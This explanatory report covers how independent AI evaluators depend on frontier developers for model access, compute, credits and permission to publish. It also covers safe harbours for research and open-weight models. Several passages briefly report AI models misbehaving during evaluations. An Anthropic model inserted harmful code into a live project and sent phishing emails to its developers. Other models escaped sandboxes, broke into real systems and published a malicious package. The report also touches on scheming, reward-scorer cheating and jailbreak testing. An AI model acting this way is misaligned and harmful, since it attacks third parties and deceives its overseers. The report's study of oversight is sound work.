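# Dependence of independent AI researchers and evaluators on frontier developers

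## Who checks frontier AI companies from outside, and what they need from them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and test them for faults and dangerous abilities. A much smaller number of outside evaluators also test the models or examine how well a developer manages its risks. They can rarely do this without the developer's help. Most need access to its models, many need its documents or compute (the chips and running time that testing takes), some depend on its fees for income, and some have needed its permission to publish.

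*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the systems that qualify change as the best models improve. Frontier AI companies are commercial. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists Meta and Google DeepMind, a part of Google, as for-profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and has since turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Futurism reported that Microsoft came out of that conversion with a 27 percent stake, one percentage point more than OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

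### Four kinds of checker

University researchers depend least on the developers. An academic with a grant can test a public chatbot or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run without the developer's continuing permission. But academics usually lack compute and access to models before release.

Some nonprofits specialise in checking AI companies from outside. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or gifts from frontier companies' employees. It does accept model access and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds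 open-source tools for inspecting AI systems and pays for them with philanthropic money, according to its donor appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*.

Commercial evaluators are more varied, and one of the best known only recently became commercial. Apollo Research looks for what it calls scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. It previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that hosts a project and holds its money. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, with venture investors and a new product for monitoring AI agents. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of both the company and its funders, with a mandate to put the mission first. But it also said it would offer the product first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, so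 the firms it evaluates may become customers for both evaluations and monitoring.

Irregular, an Israeli company of about 50 people, builds sealed test environments in which AI models attack simulated targets. Its customers include Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Venture capital funds its growth. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) described a new round, not yet final in late September, about a year after the company announced an $80 million round.

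Accenture, the listed consulting firm, entered the field in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of testing. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for some 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore also stands to lose business if Claude's reputation suffers, whoever pays for the evaluation.

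The remaining kind of outside evaluator is the government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release. Nine countries and the European Union make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on fees from developers, but their legal power to demand access varies by country.

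The four kinds overlap, so a body's legal form is a poor guide to what it relies on. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is also an assistant professor at Berkeley, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. METR receives money from the UK institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. Philanthropists still support some of Apollo's research.

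### Dependence, capture and absorption

Three things can go wrong between a checker and a company, and people often run them together under the word "independence".

Dependence means relying on something, whether money or anything else, that the company being evaluated supplies or controls and can withdraw at its discretion. METR takes no money from the companies and is not part of any developer, but part of its work would stop if they cut off its access. Dependence does not necessarily bias findings. The UK institute needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, yet in August 2026 it still reported an unfavorable result about one of Anthropic's. During an evaluation that allowed internet access, the model made up people, inserted harmful code into a software project in active use, and tried to trick its developers with phishing emails, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular,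 firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

A checker is captured when its choices or findings serve the interests of those it checks, whether or not they openly pressure it. For example, an academic might test an open-weight model on her university's machines with a public grant. She needs nothing from the developer and has no plan to join it. But she trained alongside its staff, still sees them socially and shares their view of which risks are serious, so it never occurs to her to run the test that would embarrass them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, overlaps heavily with company staff and could become an ideological "monoculture". Nobody has measured how far this skews results.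 Still, their comparison with forensic science is fair, because that field had to build safeguards against bias when skill and good intentions were not enough.

Absorption is the movement of a checker's staff, organisation or agenda into the companies it checks. Suppose a well-funded nonprofit studies only public models, publishes harsh and accurate reports, and then loses its best engineer to a developer. The nonprofit depended on nobody and its reports were sound, but one fewer person outside the companies can now do the work. METR competes directly with frontier companies for staff, as Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. The sale of a checker is absorption only if the buyer is one of the companies it checks. Beacon, which bought the AI-testing startup Haize Labs in September 2026, is not a frontier developer and planned to use the startup's testing skills on 45 software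 companies, according to Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*.

### The chain an outside finding must pass

Suppose a model has a serious fault. Before the public learns of it from an outsider, four things have to happen. The outsider must reach the evidence, have the resources to analyse it, be willing to report what it shows, and be free to publish. If A, B, C and D stand for these four events, the chance that the finding comes out is

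P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four factors is 0.8. Their product is about 0.41, so an outsider with good odds at every stage still fails more often than not. Raising one factor to 1 lifts the product only to 0.51, and reaching 0.8 would require every factor to be about 0.95. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. For example, even a fearless laboratory with unlimited compute can't report on a model it has never had access to.

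The probabilities can be multiplied even if the links aren't independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier links holding. In practice, the links often do depend on one another. For example, a company that fears what an outsider might publish can limit the outsider's access at the start.

The evidence outside evaluators need may exist only temporarily, or only inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that outsiders who test only the finished version of a model could not have caught this, since the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it places evaluators inside developers, but testing the final model cannot show what an earlier version did.

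*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the ability to run rigorous outside evaluations is concentrated in a few well-resourced organisations.

It is hard to observe from outside whether evaluators are willing to criticise the companies. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI writes that insiders have told him they cannot criticise the companies publicly without losing access to the models. This is anonymous hearsay from a declared opponent of the evaluators, but the incentive he describes exists because the companies decide who gets access to unreleased models and when.

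He has better evidence on freedom to publish, from an interview in which METR's chief executive declined to call its work so far meaningful oversight. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and "didn't have formal authorisation to alert anyone". Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits with the same weakness, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

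In all of these cases, the same party influences several links at once. Kalkar and colleagues make the broad claim that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Adding outside evaluators helps only to the extent that they don't all fail for the same reason.

### Why ask outsiders at all

Developers employ large, capable teams to test their own models, so one might ask why outside checking is worth the effort if it is this fragile.

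Part of the answer is commercial. A developer that finds a serious fault late has to delay a release, spend money on a fix or admit to a weakness, while its competitors carry on. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. This pressure can weaken a test without anyone lying, if the team stops looking a little sooner than it would with nothing at stake.

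Outside evaluation would be useful even for a company indifferent to money, because people who work closely together come to share assumptions about what their system does and which failures are worth testing for, and those with doubts learn to keep quiet. Outsiders with different habits may try something the team has not thought of, and those who have tested several companies' models can recognise patterns that no single company could see. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that when companies evaluate their own models, the tests are biased and the results may not carry over to other settings.

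The best concrete evidence for outside testing comes from the UK and US government institutes. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release testing found safety problems, which the developers then fixed before launch. It is hard to know whether the companies' own staff would have found the same problems a month later. The paper's many authors also include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have an obvious interest in more auditing. Still, fixing a fault before release is a gain, whoever reports it. The developers accept a narrower case for outside testing. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says outside assessors can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure what they should.

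The ControlAI adviser draws the opposite conclusion from the evaluators' weakness. He argues that if evaluators depend on the companies, their presence gives people unearned reassurance about the companies, and leaves the public to prove danger when the developer should have to prove safety. One reader replied that lawmakers will find it easier to mandate outside testing if competent testers already exist. The reader seems right about the need for testers, but this does not answer the complaint about reassurance, which applies wherever people take "tested by outsiders" to mean "found safe". The UK institute, for example, says it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

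Another argument for leaving the checks to a developer's own staff is that they have the training records, the unfinished versions of the model and months of experience with it. An outsider with two weeks and restricted access can miss a real danger, or mistake a quirk of the test for one.

Outside evaluators can also do damage. In 2026 Irregular misconfigured a test environment that should have had no internet access, and models from several of its clients got out and attacked real systems. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 real machines. An OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. The public learned of these incidents from the developers' disclosures. When Martin asked whether other clients had had the same problem, Irregular would not say. Its customers do not seem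 to have held the episode against it. In September its co-founder told Globes that the publicity had done no harm and that the company's work for the leading developers had grown.

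## The compute gap between universities and companies

Outside researchers with access to a model still need computing power to study it, and frontier companies have thousands of times more than the best-equipped universities. Much useful work needs only a few chips, so the gap harms outside checking less than its size suggests. It mostly prevents outsiders from studying training, where some of the worst faults begin.

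### How the gap opened and how wide it is

In the early 2010s universities still built most of the largest machine-learning models. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the biggest models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories' share of the models trained with the most compute fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent over roughly the same period. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that academics who could no longer build such models would also lose the ability to scrutinise them.

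Academia's share has since shrunk almost to nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 percent), companies and universities together produced five, and academia alone produced one. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. Its staff pick the models by hand, so the list is a fair guide to who releases prominent models but a poor measure of research quality.

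The usual unit for comparing stocks of AI chips is the H100, an Nvidia processor designed for AI work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned around five million and Meta 2.3 million, but both use many of their chips for tasks such as recommending content, and Google rents much of its stock to cloud customers. These estimates are tentative. The OpenAI estimate is the firmest because the company disclosed how much power its data centres can draw.

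Universities buy far fewer chips than companies do. Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a purchase of 600 and Princeton a purchase of 300, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Those orders put the three among the best-supplied universities in the world. An academic with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight.

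A university also tends to buy a cluster once and keep it for years, while the companies keep building. The size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest at that time was xAI's site of about 100,000 H100s, about 330 times as many as Princeton ordered. If the trend has held, the largest data centre in December 2026 is more than 5,000 times the size of Princeton's cluster.

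Spending has climbed similarly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year.

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outsiders with money can rent some of the rest. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. At that price, a fixed research grant buys nearly a quarter less compute than before.

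### One training run on a university's chips

A worked example gives a better feel for the gap. Suppose a university wants to train a model using 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) on 300 H100s. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed. Together they manage

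300 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second,

and the run takes 10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^17), or about 8.3 × 10^8 seconds. That is 26 years.

The same calculation gives very different results for other owners. The table includes two public supercomputers that opened in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol and JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, and counts each of their Nvidia chips as one H100.

| Who has the chips | Number | Time for 10^26 operations |
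|---|---|---|
| An academic at the top of the typical range | 8 | 990 years |
| Princeton (2024 order) | 300 | 26 years |
| UT Austin (2024 order) | 600 | 13 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 17 months |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 4 months |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million | 41 hours |

No developer would put its whole stock on one run, so the last row is only a measure of scale.

The figure of 10^26 operations is close to what frontier developers use to train a model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, and that public estimates have usually been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter on the post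 pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

A government willing to dedicate JUPITER to the task for four months could, in theory, complete a frontier-sized training run. It would still be far from having a frontier model, because the final run is a small part of the cost of developing one. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours under the assumptions above. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million, under 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter.

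Most of the rest of the money goes to research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies generally spend most of their compute on experiments. Developers use these experiments to learn what to put into the final training run, and they mostly keep the results private. They did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

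### Which research needs that much computing

The compute gap most limits research on training. To find out how a dangerous ability or unwanted behavior develops, a researcher has to train models, often many times with one thing changed. Academics can do this with small models, but they cannot easily tell whether the results hold for large ones. Epoch AI notes that some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring bigger gains as training compute increases. A safety technique could also become more or less effective with more compute, and a researcher with eight chips could not check.

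Outsiders sometimes catch up with companies. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. This is encouraging, but AlphaFold 2 was a specialised system and far smaller than a frontier language model.

Universities can do only some of the research on reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a scoring program rewards the good attempts, and the training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It is a natural place to look for safety problems, since a model can learn to cheat the scorer. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate many complete attempts, which get longer as the tasks get harder. A university group can run such experiments on a small open-weight model with short tasks, but not on a frontier model that works for hours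 at a time.

Researchers can produce a capable model with less compute by training a small one on the written output of a large one. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but adds that a wide range of reasoning skills still seems to require reinforcement learning at scale. The method also has a drawback for safety researchers, who can learn little from the small model about how the large one acquired its behaviour.

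Interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's parameters and activations how it produces its answers, is much less affected. It first requires enough memory to hold the model. A model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100 chip, which has 80. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips, which is too many for most academics but a small fraction of Princeton's cluster. Some methods require more than this because they train additional networks on the activations. However many chips outsiders have, they usually cannot look inside Claude or GPT because the companies do not release the parameters.

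Testing a finished model requires the fewest chips. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the tester needs an account and money for tokens. Running a few thousand short questions is cheap. Tests in which an agent repeats long tasks often enough to give reliable averages can be expensive, which is why free tokens matter so much to METR. Testers of closed models avoid the compute gap by relying on the developer's computing power.

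### What researchers said was holding them back

In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers whether compute was the main obstacle to their research. They collected the addresses of about 27,000 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and of about 3,900 people in AI jobs in industry. In the spring and summer of 2022 they received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

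Ninety percent of respondents rated talent, skills or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also dropped or turned down projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

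Academics spent less money on compute than industry researchers, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the hours of chip time the two groups used on their most demanding projects. Academics more often said that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they weren't significantly more worried about the future.

This is good evidence against treating compute as the only barrier, and I would not stretch it further than that.

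The survey predates ChatGPT, and its respondents made up less than 2 percent of the names on the list. They were general AI researchers, few of whom would have been trying to check a frontier company. People also choose projects that fit the machines they have, as one respondent described doing on purpose, so those who never consider training a large model would not report abandoning one for lack of chips.

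However, respondents who already used more compute worried more about running short, and the academics who used the most worried more than any other group. Outsiders who want to study training at scale belong with these heavy users. Gelles and colleagues also warn that distributing compute broadly could widen the divide among researchers, since heavy users would be the most eager to claim it.

### Public computers

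Governments have tried to provide the computing power that universities cannot buy. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and technical help, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with machines capable of about 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the entire pilot would take about two years to complete the run in the example above. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to operate a permanent version.

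Even the full NAIRR plan is small by the companies' standards. It set aside $2.25 billion for resources, which would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill at its late-2026 rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week. If that share held through the first half of the year, and research took just over half of the $8.9 billion compute bill, Anthropic spent more than $250 million on compute for safety work in those six months. The NAIRR plan allowed under $190 million per six months for all AI research in the country.

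Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource, of which Isambard-AI is the largest machine. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The European Union buys and runs supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership with about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. AI researchers share one of these machines, JUPITER, with climate scientists, physicists and others, so no safety group could expect to have it to itself for four months. In 2023 Canada's national computing platform could meet only about a fifth of the demand for AI chips.

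Public machines appeal to outside evaluators because the company under evaluation can't switch them off. A government can shut them down or let their funding lapse, but it has less reason to do so over a single paper that embarrasses an AI company. In the United States, public computing resources are not fully separate from the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that donated resources to the NAIRR pilot, and a researcher who receives OpenAI credits through a public programme still relies on OpenAI.

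### Credits from the companies

Many academics get computing directly from the companies as credits, which pay for queries to a company's models or time on its cloud computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the published terms of the main credit programmes as of December 2025.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives credits for individual projects. OpenAI does not disclose how long the credits last and decides at its discretion whether to renew them. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also gives credits by project, for safety research, and recipients must apply again for more. Amazon's cloud credits last 12 months. Google's expire at the end of each cycle, after which researchers compete for the next round. None of the programmes renews credits automatically, and none of the commercial ones has public rules on what recipients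 may publish.

Cloud credits can give researchers more independence than model credits, because researchers can use them to run open-weight models without the developer's approval. But the largest cloud providers have their own interests in frontier AI. Google develops frontier models, Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's computing. A researcher who studies Claude on Amazon credits therefore still depends on a company with close commercial ties to Anthropic.

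Adan and colleagues report no case of a company withdrawing credits because it disliked a result. They are concerned that researchers may avoid such work in advance, and they draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure even when nobody censors them. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the studies researchers decide not to attempt. The practical damage from short-term support is easier to see. The IrokoBench team, which built a set of tests in 17 African languages, pieced together support from five short-term sources and had no computing secured beyond the project. They would have had to seek support again when the next generation of models came out.

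### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues studied how these arrangements affect an evaluator's independence. They examined African projects and international tests using a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divided power into design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and access to models.

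The study covers 12 African evaluation projects carried out between late 2022 and the end of 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers independently coded each project using public documents, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

In four of the projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design, while Africans supplied labour or data, or the project just drew on published African knowledge. In five, African teams designed the work but controlled none of the infrastructure it would need. Only three had African design and at least partial African control of the resources. Where the coders could judge independence, they rated teams that controlled only the design "partial" at most.

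The amount of computing explains little of this. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that reached "high" independence, used about 20 hours of chip time, which it paid for with a philanthropic grant. The other project with that rating, SAfriSenti, a collection of South African social media posts, ran on university computers and some rented cloud time. At the opposite end of the scale, researchers in Barcelona tested a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries contributed scans, but the paper credits their staff only with collecting images. They could have afforded the card but, in Adan and colleagues' reading, lacked the expertise, institutional backing and authority to run the study.

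Government institutes divide the work in the same way. Adan and colleagues coded the roles that all ten members of the international network of institutes played in the three joint tests it had published. Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three and ran models in each. For a July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring guides. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national income cannot fully explain the difference.

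This arrangement may have made the scoring less accurate. In the July 2025 exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scorer. Adan and colleagues caution that they cannot establish from their records that the arrangement caused the disagreements.

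The study's main weakness is that it relies on documents. When a report mentions no model runs by Kenya, there may have been none, or the report may have omitted them. The documents also can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to specialise in something else. The link between infrastructure and independence is also partly a matter of definition, as Adan and colleagues admit, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They treat a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Under a stricter rule based on who could pay for the next study, Sunbird would look less secure.

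The results are also harder to apply to frontier companies, because neither of the two highly independent projects tested a frontier developer's closed model. Sunbird evaluated speech-recognition models it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing multilingual models. Uhura, a benchmark by the African research community Masakhane, was the project that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its team controlled the design and published freely. OpenAI employees were among the co-authors, and OpenAI gave the team free credits to pay for queries. The coders rated the project's independence as partial, because researchers could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended the team's access.

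## Testing public products and open models without permission

A researcher can test a developer's released products and models without an agreement with the developer. She can open an account on a chat product such as ChatGPT, pay for queries through a programming interface (API), or download an open-weight model and run it herself. No company reviews her draft or decides whether she may publish. But if she works through an account, the company can close it, and the terms of service may forbid her test.

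### What an account gives access to

A chat product is the right place to measure what ordinary users encounter. A researcher can write as a distressed teenager and record the advice, or ask about an election in several languages. Explaining the results is harder because, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, when a closed system declines a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the question, or the interface cut the answer short. The company can also change the product from one week to the next, so a second researcher may be unable to repeat the test.

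An API suits measurement better because a program can send the same question to a named model thousands of times, which is necessary for finding rare faults. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no fault in n tries is (1 − p)^n. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tries, that chance falls to about 5 percent after 3,000 queries. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 500 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, the 3,000 queries would cost $33. Catching a one-in-a-million fault with the same confidence would cost about $33,000. A product that answers 100 million questions a day would produce that fault about 100 times daily.

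Testing a model through its API can miss faults in a product built on it, or find faults that the product does not have. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with rival models, it left out an automatic review step and a confirmation policy that it normally adds to its products Codex and ChatGPT Work.

People with ordinary accounts can test only the models a company has chosen to sell. According to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November 2026 but kept Mythos, a less guarded version, for vetted groups. A member of the public can therefore test how well Fable's safeguards hold but not what the model would do without them. The public also has no access to models that a company uses internally before release, its training data or its monitoring records.

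Developers also often hide the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers, although it is one of the better places to look for deception. OpenAI treats this text as proprietary. Its reward programme for reports of safety flaws counts exposure of the reasoning as a flaw, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. By contrast, Willison could save the reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, directly from its paid interface.

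Finally, every query passes through the developer's servers, so using a secret set of test questions even once reveals them to the developer.

### What the terms forbid

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the ordinary work of safety testing, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The companies had aimed these rules at abusers but did not explain when a researcher would be exempt. The rules also allowed the companies to close accounts without giving reasons, or to sue.

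Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They describe only one in detail. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Such suspensions came without refunds, and the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or whether the companies had good grounds. It also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

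I suspect the bigger loss is the research people avoid. In informal conversations, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder tests, such as text attacks rather than more provocative images, or shared findings only with close contacts. These conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred from starting, so they probably understate the problem.

Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over breaking technical locks on copyrighted work. It is unsettled how either law applies to prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI made a similar argument in response to the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, alleging as part of its defence that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to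 hacking. Some tests, especially those that produce illegal images, can also be crimes even if the company approves of them.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" consisting of two promises from developers. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorised under the hacking law, and would waive any terms that conflict with it. Under the technical promise, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would hear appeals and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep away from other people's data, and withhold details for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

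How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but each kept "final and sole discretion" over that question. Longpre and colleagues wanted to take the decision away from the companies.

One objection is that an abuser can claim to be a researcher. They reply that protection would depend on what a person did, so anyone who misused a finding would lose it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, since a court can examine conduct months later. It works less well for account access, because a company has to decide whether to block a request for a working cyberattack before it knows what the person will do with the answer. They therefore also suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance. Researchers would then need permission again,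 but from the vetting body instead of the company.

### Protections since 2024

After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking for wider protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which several of the same researchers wrote, again reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But it relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence of how policies had changed by 2025.

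In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a request to exempt research on generative AI from Section 1201. The US Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as research into security flaws, so testing for bias or deception may not qualify, and a later administration could drop the policy.

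The closest thing to an industry standard is a safe-harbour text for good-faith AI research that HackerOne (2026) published in January. HackerOne runs programmes in which firms reward people for reporting flaws. CyberScoop described the text as an attempt to give AI safety researchers the kind of protection that security researchers have. HackerOne's customers can use it alongside the company's older text for ordinary software, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. It binds only companies that adopt it, and there is no public sign so far that a frontier developer has adopted it.

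OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made a broader promise by signing the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. However, each company sets its own criteria for selecting evaluators. As of December 2026, the people a company has already accepted therefore have the firmest protection, while anyone else testing through an ordinary account mostly depends on the company choosing not to act against them.

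### How far open-weight models free outsiders

A researcher who has downloaded a model doesn't need an account that the developer could suspend. She can retrain the model, examine its internals or remove its safeguards, and others can repeat her experiment years later on exactly the same model. Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason so much of the testing they knew of used Meta's Llama models.

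Researchers can also run tests that the developers of closed models try to block. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes one from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

This freedom has limits. Open-weight models come with licences, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in litigation over intellectual property. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data private. The best of these models are large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, and just holding them in memory at one byte each would take nearly 40 H100 chips.

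Open models also trail closed ones, but only by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind what the companies have internally.

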